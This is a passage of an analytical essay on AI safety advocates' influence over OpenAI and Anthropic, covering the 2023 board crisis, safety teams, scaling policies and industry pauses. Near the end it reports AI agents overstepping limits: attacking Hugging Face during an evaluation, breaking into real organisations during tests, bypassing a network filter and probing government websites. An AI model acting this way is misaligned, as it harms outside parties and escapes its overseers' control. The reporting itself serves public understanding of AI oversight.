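In 2019, OpenAI created its for-profit arm and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. Formally, the safety advocates lost nothing, because the non-profit's board controlled the new company and OpenAI capped investors' profits. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had joined the board in November 2018, later testified that she was "cautiously optimistic" about a structure designed to resist pressure from investors. She added that the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, Piedmont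 Exedra reported.

In practice, the board now needed the cooperation of people it could not command. Microsoft supplied money and computing power, and employees came to hold stakes whose value depended on commercial success. Open Philanthropy's grant of $10 million a year was also small compared with Microsoft's $1 billion investment, so a threat not to renew the grant would have had little effect.

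Around the end of 2020, Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, and in 2021 they founded a rival company, Anthropic. Christiano left at about the same time. Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, gave up his board seat in 2021. Within about a year, most of Open Philanthropy's contacts at OpenAI had gone. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021. Three other directors left in 2023, and the board had not replaced them by November.

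Three of the six remaining directors worked at OpenAI. They were Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora. The board could dismiss the chief executive by a simple majority, without asking investors, and Microsoft had no seat. But the three outside directors needed a fourth vote, and only Sutskever was likely to provide it.

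### The memo and the Toner paper

Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns with Altman for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* reproduces part of the sworn evidence he gave in 2025 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He thought the board should fire Altman, and at the outside directors' request he had written a 52-page memo that accused Altman on its first page of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

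Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever repeated her account of why Altman had left an earlier job, but did not check it with the colleague who had told her. He also repeated her claim that another company had in effect fired Brockman. When a lawyer asked why he had not checked this with Brockman, he replied, "It didn't occur to me." He testified that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge in such matters.

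In October 2023, Toner and two colleagues published a paper on how governments and companies can show that their promises are sincere. They compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back a model of its own. Sutskever thought it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to publish such a paper. He discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea.

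Altman's handling of the dispute gave the other directors one more reason to distrust him. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, he misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed. This mattered so much partly because, if an ally of Altman had taken Toner's seat, his opponents would have had at most three of the six votes.

Early news reports presented the dismissal as a dispute over safety. Fortune (2023) repeated a report that Altman and Sutskever disagreed about how fast to commercialise AI, and Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues wrote in The Information that the dismissal followed arguments among employees about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. The sworn evidence is mostly about Altman's honesty, which mattered for safety because the directors could not oversee risky releases if the chief executive misinformed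 them. They were troubled, for instance, that a version of GPT-4 had gone into use in India before OpenAI's internal safety board approved it. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board hired to review the affair, concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down but that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. It also found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

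### Five days in November

The directors voted on Thursday 16 November to remove Altman, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. On Friday they made Murati interim chief executive and announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company that day. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Victor and colleagues reported from a transcript that at least two employees at a hurried staff meeting asked Sutskever whether it was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover".

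Over the weekend, Altman and his supporters pressed for his return. McCauley testified that she and her colleagues heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them about "an evil coup". Executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. In *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever remembered Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but he didn't think the situation was that extreme.

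The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, but it did not happen. *Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI deposition* (2025), a blogger's account of the same evidence, reports that Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors were more favourable.

On Sunday 19 November, Altman negotiated unsuccessfully at OpenAI's offices. Murati had been in touch with him throughout. Fortune (2026) reported that when he asked her during the crisis whether things were going well or badly, she replied, "Sam this is very bad." On Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory.

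By Monday more than 500 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. The total later passed 750, out of a workforce that turned out to be larger than first estimated. Murati's name came first. Sutskever signed too, and wrote publicly that he had never meant to harm the company. Late on Tuesday 21 November, the two sides agreed on Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors.

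### Why legal authority was not enough

OpenAI's legal structure did not force the directors to give way. Four remained after Altman and Brockman were removed, so when Sutskever changed sides, the other three still had a majority and could have kept Shear in charge. But if the employees had carried out their threat, he would have had hardly anyone to manage. Microsoft had the computers OpenAI depended on and a licence to much of its technology, so it could have rebuilt much of the company under Altman.

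The board's authority therefore depended largely on its willingness to let OpenAI's employees leave. Toner's remark suggests that she might have accepted this, and the company's charter does put humanity's interests ahead of investors', but Sutskever would not accept it. Besides their loyalty, most employees had a financial reason to care about the outcome, because OpenAI was preparing a sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

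Some safety staff whom the board might have counted on for support also opposed it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for advanced AI, told the jury in Musk's lawsuit that she signed the letter calling for Altman's return because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. People who wanted Altman gone could reasonably prefer his return to a mass departure of staff.

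The directors had also given employees little reason to support them. They accused Altman in one sentence of lacking candour and did not publish their evidence. Much of it was Murati's screenshots, and releasing them might have exposed her and raised the legal risk. But the board's silence left Altman's account largely unanswered.

### Computing power and the end of the safety teams

Research budgets offered another kind of influence. In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike. Its task was to work out within four years how humans could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over the four years.

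The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fixed quantity of computing power, a fifth of what OpenAI had "secured" by 2023, rather than a permanent share of its supply. Researchers have estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total supply grew that fast, it would increase about 311-fold in four years, and the promised amount would be about 0.06 percent of the supply in 2027. The calculation is rough, because a company's total supply need not grow as fast as its largest training runs, and "secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received.

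Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that his group had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. OpenAI's exit agreements left departing staff little freedom to criticise the company. Campbell's group, the AGI Readiness team, ended later that year. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) Piedmont Exedra reported that she could have looked for another job at OpenAI but saw none in the work she wanted to do. She told the jury that the company would find it hard to achieve its mission without that work. She also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

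### The 2025 restructuring

The safety advocates did better in the argument over OpenAI's legal form, after they had lost their board seats. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit, and ending the non-profit's control over it. Former employees, Nobel laureates and advocacy groups objected. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, examined the plan.

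OpenAI partly backed down. It completed the conversion in October 2025, but the non-profit kept the power to appoint the company's directors and a special say over safety and security. The non-profit also kept a large stake, which a lawyer for Microsoft told the jury in Musk's case was worth about $200 billion. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour as an expert witness, testified that the non-profit had given up a great deal without properly assessing what it got in return. But his opinion depended on facts that Musk's lawyers asked him to assume.

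This influence was more modest than the power to dismiss a chief executive, but it seems to have lasted longer. The state officials could obstruct the conversion, and OpenAI's employees could not defeat them by threatening to leave.

### What Musk's lawsuit has added

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity. The trial in spring 2026 was useful to historians because the people who dismissed Altman had to explain themselves under oath. Piedmont Exedra quoted McCauley as having "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Murati supported her in recorded testimony, accusing Altman of telling different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

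The witnesses' evidence makes the decision to dismiss Altman look better founded than it did in 2023, when the public had only the board's one-sentence explanation, but it does not make the directors' planning look better. The witnesses also had their own interests. McCauley was defending her own decision, and Murati and Sutskever had since founded AI companies that compete with OpenAI.

The court that heard Musk's lawsuit never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury of nine found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* lists his demands, including $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

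Musk promised to appeal. By mid-August 2026 he had asked the court for the separate final judgment he needed to appeal immediately, but had neither received it nor filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a legal commentary in Chinese. The appeal described in International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) is in a different case, about trade secrets. The rest of Musk's original lawsuit, which concerns competition law and OpenAI's counterclaims, continues, and the judge has appointed a mediator.

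### Overconfidence, a lost gamble or unused power?

The main evidence for shared overconfidence comes from November 2023, when four directors dismissed a popular chief executive without first winning over his deputies, his staff or the company's main investor. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to cheer, but had not expected them to feel strongly either way. He misjudged them even though he had worked with them for years. Kennedy's advisers made a comparable mistake in 1961, when they assumed that Cubans would rise against Castro.

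But Sutskever did not think he was invulnerable. He sent his memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about his removal, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Secrecy and speed made sense because Altman could outmanoeuvre the board if he had warning, but they also stopped the directors from finding out how employees would react. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience, which is a simpler explanation than groupthink.

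Open Philanthropy's grant looks more like a gamble. The organization had written that it was willing to spend a lot for "a relatively small chance of very large impact". Most long shots fail, so the grant's outcome is poor evidence that it was unwise. A fair judgment depends more on the harm it risked. In its write-up, Open Philanthropy discussed the possible benefits at length but not the danger that its money or reputation would help OpenAI build powerful AI sooner. It may have considered this danger privately, since it said it could not easily communicate its full thinking. Hoffman raised the danger publicly in April 2017, after the grant was announced but with almost all of its three-year term remaining.

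In August 2026, Richard Ngo, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, started a debate about whether safety advocates had underestimated their power. He said the alignment community had meant to advance safety faster than AI capabilities but did the reverse, largely by contributing to large language models and ChatGPT. He blamed a habit of treating an outcome as so inevitable that one's own contribution hardly counts. Very few people took advanced AI seriously in the 2010s, so each could make a large difference. He thought they should have asked what the whole field ought to do, rather than what one more person would change.

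Some who replied to Ngo thought he was blaming people for something they could not have prevented. One argued that capabilities were easier to advance than safety, and that any warning about powerful AI was bound to tempt somebody to build it. Another counted six political battles at OpenAI, from Musk's departure to the 2025 restructuring, and credited the safety side with winning only two. That count is generous, because Musk's departure was a fight over who would control the company and hardly a victory for safety. A third pointed out that safety advocates had overestimated themselves elsewhere, as when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute planned in its early years to build a safe superhuman AI with a small team.

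Ngo and the critics who stress the community's weakness may both be right, because speeding up a company takes a different kind of power from restraining it. A safety-minded researcher speeds OpenAI up by improving its models, but to slow it down, the same researcher has to persuade managers, investors and colleagues to give something up. Safety advocates could therefore have underrated how much they were helping OpenAI while overrating their ability to stop it later. The two mistakes together would have made their plan more dangerous than either one alone, because the advocates would have strengthened an organisation they could not steer.

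### Were there contingency plans?

Janis expected a group suffering from groupthink to prepare no fallback. Open Philanthropy did plan to review its partnership with OpenAI, informally each year and more fully after three years. It would ask whether the partnership had changed anything OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still among the leading AI groups, and how far the two organizations still agreed. These were sensible ways to notice a failure, but the write-up did not explain what Open Philanthropy would do if OpenAI became very powerful and stopped listening. By 2020, withholding money would not have hurt the company much.

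In November 2023 the directors had Murati ready as a successor, but their plan depended on her loyalty. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, so they had some reason to expect her support. When they lost it, they turned to Shear and to talks with Anthropic, apparently improvising. Nobody has produced a plan from before the vote for what to do if the staff revolted or Microsoft hired them. Only part of the evidence is public, so the directors may have discussed one, but nothing they did that weekend suggests it.

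The illusion of invulnerability is **partly present**. The board showed signs of it when it took a very large risk and behaved as though its legal authority would be enough. Open Philanthropy is a counterexample, because it had openly described its own decision as a long shot. Even the board's case falls short of "present", because there is no good evidence that anyone warned the directors of a staff revolt before the vote. When the executives warned them afterwards, Toner gave a reason for disagreeing, and the board eventually gave way. Inexperience and haste explain the board's mistakes about as well as shared overconfidence does. The four directors were also not the close-knit group that Janis had in mind. Sutskever testified that he had not often dealt with Toner or McCauley before their discussions about Altman.

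## Is the case for safety-minded companies building frontier AI a rationalization?

Safety advocates helped to build OpenAI partly because they thought people who fear powerful AI should build it themselves before less careful people do. The same argument later led to the founding of Anthropic. Critics consider it a case of what Janis called collective rationalization, in which a group's members explain away warnings together. The argument could be correct even though it is convenient for anyone who would enjoy building powerful AI.

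### The argument and its history

The argument has four premises:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI soon, whatever any one company does.
2. The result will be safer if careful developers are at the front when it happens.
3. Useful safety research needs frontier models to work on.
4. Companies at the front can influence their rivals' habits and governments' rules.

If all four claims are true, a company that takes the danger seriously should build frontier models and try to keep up with the leaders. The argument depends most on the claim that powerful AI is inevitable. If a careful company could delay powerful AI by many years just by staying out, it would have a much weaker case for building frontier models.

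Sam Altman made this case in an email to Elon Musk in May 2015, months before they founded OpenAI. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He did not explain why OpenAI would be safer than Google.

The claim about research became prominent as OpenAI's language models grew. In 2019 Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was pushing to make them larger. He told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation with people about human values.

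Anthropic (2023) published the fullest version of the argument in *Core Views on AI Safety*. It expected AI to have a very large impact, perhaps within a decade, and wrote that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably. It argued that some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers confined to small ones could miss what mattered most. Anthropic thought safety might be easy, difficult but achievable, or practically impossible. In the last case, it saw its job as gathering the evidence and raising the alarm, so that the world could prevent anyone from building dangerous systems.

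*Core Views* openly discusses the main objection, that safety research on large models might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and calls this a difficult trade-off. Anthropic wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and generally did not publish work that would. It had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and used it for research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in 2023.

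### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a careful company has a 25 percent chance of leading the field when AI becomes dangerous, and that if it leads, it will cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 percent to 12. On average, the company's existence then lowers the risk by a quarter of 8 percentage points, or 2 points.

But the company also speeds up AI development by training researchers, attracting investment and giving its rivals a reason to hurry, which leaves the world less time to prepare for dangerous systems. If the company otherwise lowers risk by 2 points, it still makes the world safer when this speedup adds 1 point of risk, but makes it more dangerous when the speedup adds 3.

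All of these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. How much the company speeds up AI development may be the hardest to estimate, because it depends on what others would have done if the company had never existed. The company also causes this harm whether or not it ends up in the lead, but most of the benefit in the example comes only if it does.

The 8 points are just as uncertain, because they depend on which company would have led instead. If there is an even chance that the alternative leader would have been equally careful, the average gain from leading falls to 4 points and the company's expected benefit to 1 point. An extra point of risk from acceleration would then cancel that benefit. This matters for Anthropic because two of its main rivals, OpenAI and DeepMind, also had founders who worried about AI risk. But a company that never leads may still do some good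 by publishing safety research that others use or by supporting a useful law.

Two people who sincerely want to reduce the risk could choose different plausible numbers and reach opposite conclusions about whether founding the company is justified. Salary, prestige and the pleasure of the work can easily influence the choice of numbers without anyone noticing.

### Richard Ngo's case

Richard Ngo followed his first critique of August 2026 with *What just happened?* (2026), a long history of the three leading AI companies. It sets out the evidence for his charge that safety researchers mostly advanced capabilities. Ngo worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, and he includes himself among those who reasoned badly.

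Much of his case concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving, Jan Leike and Amodei all worked on it. Some of them saw it as a first step towards "scalable oversight", meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't check unaided. According to Ngo, the later steps mostly never came, but RLHF turned out to be very good for making a chatbot that people wanted to use.

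OpenAI reported that its human raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model trained with RLHF, to those of a model more than 100 times its size. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, pointed out that the comparison probably overstates InstructGPT's advantage, because OpenAI had trained it to please such raters. Ngo later conceded that correcting for this might greatly reduce the advantage. Christiano thinks that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect on the world if OpenAI had simply trained it to imitate good conversations instead of using RLHF. Ngo doubts this and mentions Sydney, an early Microsoft chatbot that he says was not trained with RLHF and behaved erratically.

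ChatGPT also drew partly on WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that could search the internet. A member of the WebGPT team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". John Schulman, who led the WebGPT work, justified it on safety grounds, arguing roughly that a model able to look things up would be more honest. This argument helped persuade several safety-minded researchers to join the project. Another researcher who was at OpenAI then replied to Ngo that he had told everyone involved at the time that the argument was a poor one, but he did not describe how his colleagues answered.

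DeepMind's leaders thought an AI system needed experience of a real or simulated environment, and they paid little attention to OpenAI's early language models. Irving arrived from OpenAI and argued that language was enough. In 2020, he and a colleague started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had expected the method to be too simple to work, but later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

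In its first paper, Anthropic presented a general-purpose language assistant as a "laboratory for alignment", where researchers would try to make an AI system helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo objects that no such assistant existed, so the researchers had to build one first, and that it was a forerunner of Claude. He considers it absurd to describe building it as tackling alignment directly.

By 2022, all three companies had a chatbot of this kind, and people who thought of themselves as safety researchers had played a large part in each. This part of Ngo's history most weakens the claim of inevitability. Each team could tell itself that someone else would build one anyway, but the most likely builder was another team of safety researchers reasoning the same way.

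A researcher who replied to Ngo offered some independent evidence that the field had trouble telling safety from capability. He and his colleagues had tested a range of safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and found that on about half of them a model's score closely followed its general ability. A laboratory could therefore report safety progress on those tests just by building a more capable model.

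Ngo's history relies partly on his memory, conversations and books about the companies, and he has had to correct it. He accused Amodei of refusing to hold back even OpenAI's paper on "scaling laws", which showed that language models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power. Ngo withdrew the accusation after readers replied that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo also reports that Christiano did not support the push to scale up GPT-2, so the people he blames most disagreed with each other about how fast to go.

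Ngo claims that people who keep producing the opposite of what they say they want, a pattern he calls "pessimization", should not be trusted with great power. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world.

### Jumping down the slippery slope

Ngo says people are "jumping down the slippery slope" when they treat a bad outcome as inevitable and end up bringing it about sooner. He cites Altman's 2015 email as a central example.

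Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI shows how the mistake can happen. The grant looked marginal next to the pledges OpenAI's founders had announced, but TechCrunch later reported that donors had given only $133 million. If that figure is right, Open Philanthropy provided more than a fifth of all donations to OpenAI.

A popular argument about "overhangs" encouraged the same habit. Suppose researchers neglect AI for ten years while chips keep improving. When somebody then makes a serious attempt, they can use all that spare computing power at once, and AI may advance faster than anyone can respond. By this reasoning, steady progress now makes later progress more gradual. Christiano used a version of this argument to defend his work on RLHF. Altman also used a version, and Ngo accepted the argument at the time.

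Ngo objects that people applied the argument to whatever they happened to be speeding up, and always assumed that something else would hold AI back later. Some justified faster progress in algorithms by saying that chips would remain scarce, while others worked to end the chip shortage. Ngo realised that Altman had misled him when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would create the surplus Altman had said he wanted to avoid.

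One reader thought Ngo had misunderstood the argument, because its supporters always accepted that progress now would bring powerful AI sooner. They claimed that the most dangerous stage would then last longer, since fewer chips would exist when AI reached it, and that the extra months would be valuable to researchers and governments. Another reader replied that this claim now looked weaker, because AI systems seem likely to start improving themselves just as spending on chips is rising fastest. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team and defends most of Christiano's other reasons, agreed that the overhang arguments seemed "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

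Ngo's remedy is to ask what the whole field should do. He thinks people who asked this would be much less likely to try to limit harm by joining companies they consider unethical. But a reader applied the same test and reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that if everyone who feared AI refused to build it, only people who did not fear it would be left to do so.

Ngo believes the safety community is repeating its past mistake. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* reproduces his list of four current errors. One is "Trusting Anthropic too much", as the community once trusted OpenAI. Another is work on automating alignment research, which he considers very similar to work on making AI more capable.

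### The replies

Some of Ngo's critics defended Anthropic by comparing it with whoever would have taken its place. One argued that Anthropic had done more good safety work than another company would have at the same stage, and that the world now had a frontier company that feared AI takeover and would probably support a pause. Ngo answered that this reasoning can be circular, because a company that believes the world is better off with it in the lead can always conclude that it must not fall behind. It then never makes a large sacrifice for safety, and the benefit keeps being postponed.

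Defenders and critics of these companies each chose a comparison that suited their case. The present world probably has better safety methods for models of any given ability than a world with no safety researchers would have. It compares less favorably with a world where safety researchers existed but refused to work on capabilities. Anthropic employs many people who worry about AI but work on making it more capable, and some of them would have been doing safety research in that world.

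Defenders may well be right that capabilities were easier to advance than safety, in which case a poor record would not prove poor judgment. But this also weakens the argument for building frontier models, because a company that knew it in advance should have expected to speed up AI more than it improved safety.

Marks asked for evidence on the other side of the argument. He accepted that safety work had made AI more commercially valuable, and thought this was unavoidable because customers also dislike models that misbehave. But he thought the situation could be much worse. Models as capable as today's could be doing far more damage. They could reason in a form that people can't read, whereas many now write out a rough version of their thoughts in ordinary language. They could also be useless for research that can't be scored automatically. He suspected that today's models avoid these three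 problems partly because developers chose to build AI from language models.

He also told Ngo that he would have made many of the same choices as Christiano, and that he should change course if those choices had made the world worse. He wasn't convinced that they had, and wanted a careful account of the benefits as well as the harms. Ngo declined to attempt one because he thinks nobody can reliably work out what would otherwise have happened. That is a fair point, but it also limits Ngo's own case, because if nobody can work this out, critics can't show that the companies got it wrong.

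In defence, a different reader guessed that safety researchers had brought powerful AI forward by two to four years at most, since others were already training larger models. Even two years is half of the four years OpenAI gave its Superalignment team for its whole task.

Others cited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's early plan to build its own superhuman AI as evidence that the community had planned badly long before companies offered it money. Ngo answered that this plan would have "failed gracefully", because its first step was to develop a theory of intelligence, which needed little computing power and did not start a race. The two sides also disagreed about whether the institute still held the plan in 2016. The example suggests that ambition and weak strategy can lead people towards building AI even without a financial incentive.

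Sincere disagreement, with no hidden motive, also explains some of the record. People who expect future AI systems to do most of the safety research will worry less about reaching those systems quickly than people who think humans must solve the problem first, and who therefore see every month of acceleration as a loss.

During the discussion, somebody showed Ngo that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a severe critic of AI companies, had praised an early OpenAI paper on training models to write summaries from human feedback. Yudkowsky liked that the researchers predicted their method would break down if pushed too hard, and then measured the effect. Ngo called the praise surprising and said it moved him a bit towards thinking that the work had been "a reasonable bet at the time".

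### Did the companies say when they would stop?

People can adapt a rationalization to justify anything they want to do. One test is whether the companies stated in advance what would make them stop, and whether they kept to those conditions. Ngo similarly suggests that people who make complicated decisions should publish the beliefs that matter most to them, and say so when those beliefs change or turn out to be wrong.

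OpenAI stated one such condition in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The charter's example of a typical trigger was a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. But OpenAI could decide for itself whether a rival shared its values, and it has never publicly invoked the clause.

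Anthropic's early wish not to advance the rate of progress was vaguer still, because it had no threshold. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it outperformed its rivals on most of the common tests. Some people felt that the company had broken a promise, but it is hard to say exactly what it had promised. Ngo argues that if Amodei had discussed the intention in public, others could have responded when he began pushing the frontier.

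Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022 is much better evidence of sincerity. If Anthropic had released its chatbot first, Claude might have become the best-known one and brought the company the revenue and political influence that followed. Most of what is public about Anthropic's reasons comes from the company itself, as one of Ngo's readers noted. Even so, a company that cared only about winning probably wouldn't have waited.

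#### The scaling policy

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a far more precise set of conditions, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It defined levels of danger for its models, loosely based on the safety levels for laboratories that handle germs, and listed the safeguards each level required. If its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, it would pause training until they caught up. The policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it risked catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it might also lower its requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

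The policy did affect Anthropic's decisions. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, so it released the model with stronger safeguards, as the policy required. About a week earlier, though, it had narrowed the security standard for models requiring those safeguards, so it no longer had to protect them against some of the most capable insiders.

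Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). Transformer covered the change under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*. Anthropic replaced the old pledge with a promise to publish Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which are its plans for improving safety, and regular Risk Reports on the dangers of its models.

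Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argued that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued without them, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. In 2023 it had hoped that rivals would make similar promises and governments would turn them into law, but by 2026 the American government was prioritizing economic growth and competitiveness. Anthropic had also found that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it doubted that any company could meet the strictest security requirements alone.

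These are serious reasons, but the most important one already applied in 2023. Anthropic's founders had started the company because they believed that others would go on building AI. Its promise to pause was therefore in tension with its reason for existing, and when the two conflicted, Anthropic gave up the promise.

The kinder interpretation is that Anthropic made the promise as a bet that its rivals would copy it. To some extent they did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own safety frameworks within a year, and in 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to publish one. This is some of the best evidence that a leading company can influence the others. But neither the rivals nor the legislators created a general duty to pause. Anthropic publicly admitted that this part of the bet had failed, whereas people who are rationalizing more often pretend that nothing has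 changed.

Under the new condition, if four companies were almost level, none would have to pause even if all four adopted Anthropic's rule, because none would have a significant lead. The rule would stop only a company that was well ahead, and that company would have to judge its own lead. The rule therefore offers the least protection in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

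#### The pauses of 2026

Several companies stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026, after accidents. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

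OpenAI went further in September with a new pause in training its top models. The Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, linked the pause to an agent that had bypassed a network filter during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, reported that the company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

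These pauses weaken the claim that a company in a race cannot stop unless its rivals do. OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models while its rivals carried on, and gave up a planned release. The pauses are weaker evidence that companies keep promises made in advance, because most were responses to incidents that had already happened. A company whose agents have attacked another business also has legal and commercial reasons to stop, whether or not it cares about catastrophe.

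An earlier step by OpenAI came closer to keeping a prior commitment. On 7 August, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached its highest level of danger. The company paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. In doing so, it followed its existing safety framework, which required safeguards during development for models at that level.

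#### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI systems across the industry were starting to help build their successors, and proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would do the same, while Musk posted "Dario is right". A few days later Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and by the end of the month President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

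The essay supports the claim that leading companies have influence. The head of a small company with an outdated model could hardly have gotten a public promise from Altman. But Anthropic did not commit to slowing down. That part of the proposal depends on its competitors, as does the revised scaling policy.

Amodei's proposal is also in tension with the argument for founding his company. If the leading developers can agree to slow down, then the pace of AI was partly their choice, and they were wrong to treat it as beyond their control. If they cannot agree, his essay will have little effect on the pace. He might reply that agreement became possible only after the accidents of 2026 frightened everyone, and that Anthropic had to be a leading developer to propose it. Nobody can test that reply, because no safety-minded group with comparable resources tried to organise a slowdown from outside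 the leading companies.

### Self-serving or false?

Ngo's strongest evidence concerns motives. He admits that prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI, and that he avoided doubting Altman while he worked there. Jan Kulveit says that in early 2023 his research group in Prague saw some easy ways to make language models more capable and decided not to write them up. The group got almost no credit for this, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Kulveit thinks most people facing such incentives gradually come to believe that the rewarding choice is also the right one, rather than knowingly selling out.

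None of this shows that the argument for safety-minded companies is false. A surgeon may profit from an operation that the patient needs. Ngo has incentives too. He acknowledges that his critique favours the theoretical branch of alignment he works on, and one of his readers pointed out that his contrarian posts had won him much admiration.

Ngo would like the community to treat any argument that relies on hard-to-check alternatives as a rationalization, unless its proponent has shown unusual integrity, for instance by criticising an employer in public. A critic objected that this would demand too much conformity and rule out many good plans. The objection seems right, since Ngo's rule judges an argument by who makes it. Outsiders can examine an argument more carefully because of its proponent's motives, but they shouldn't dismiss it without examining it.

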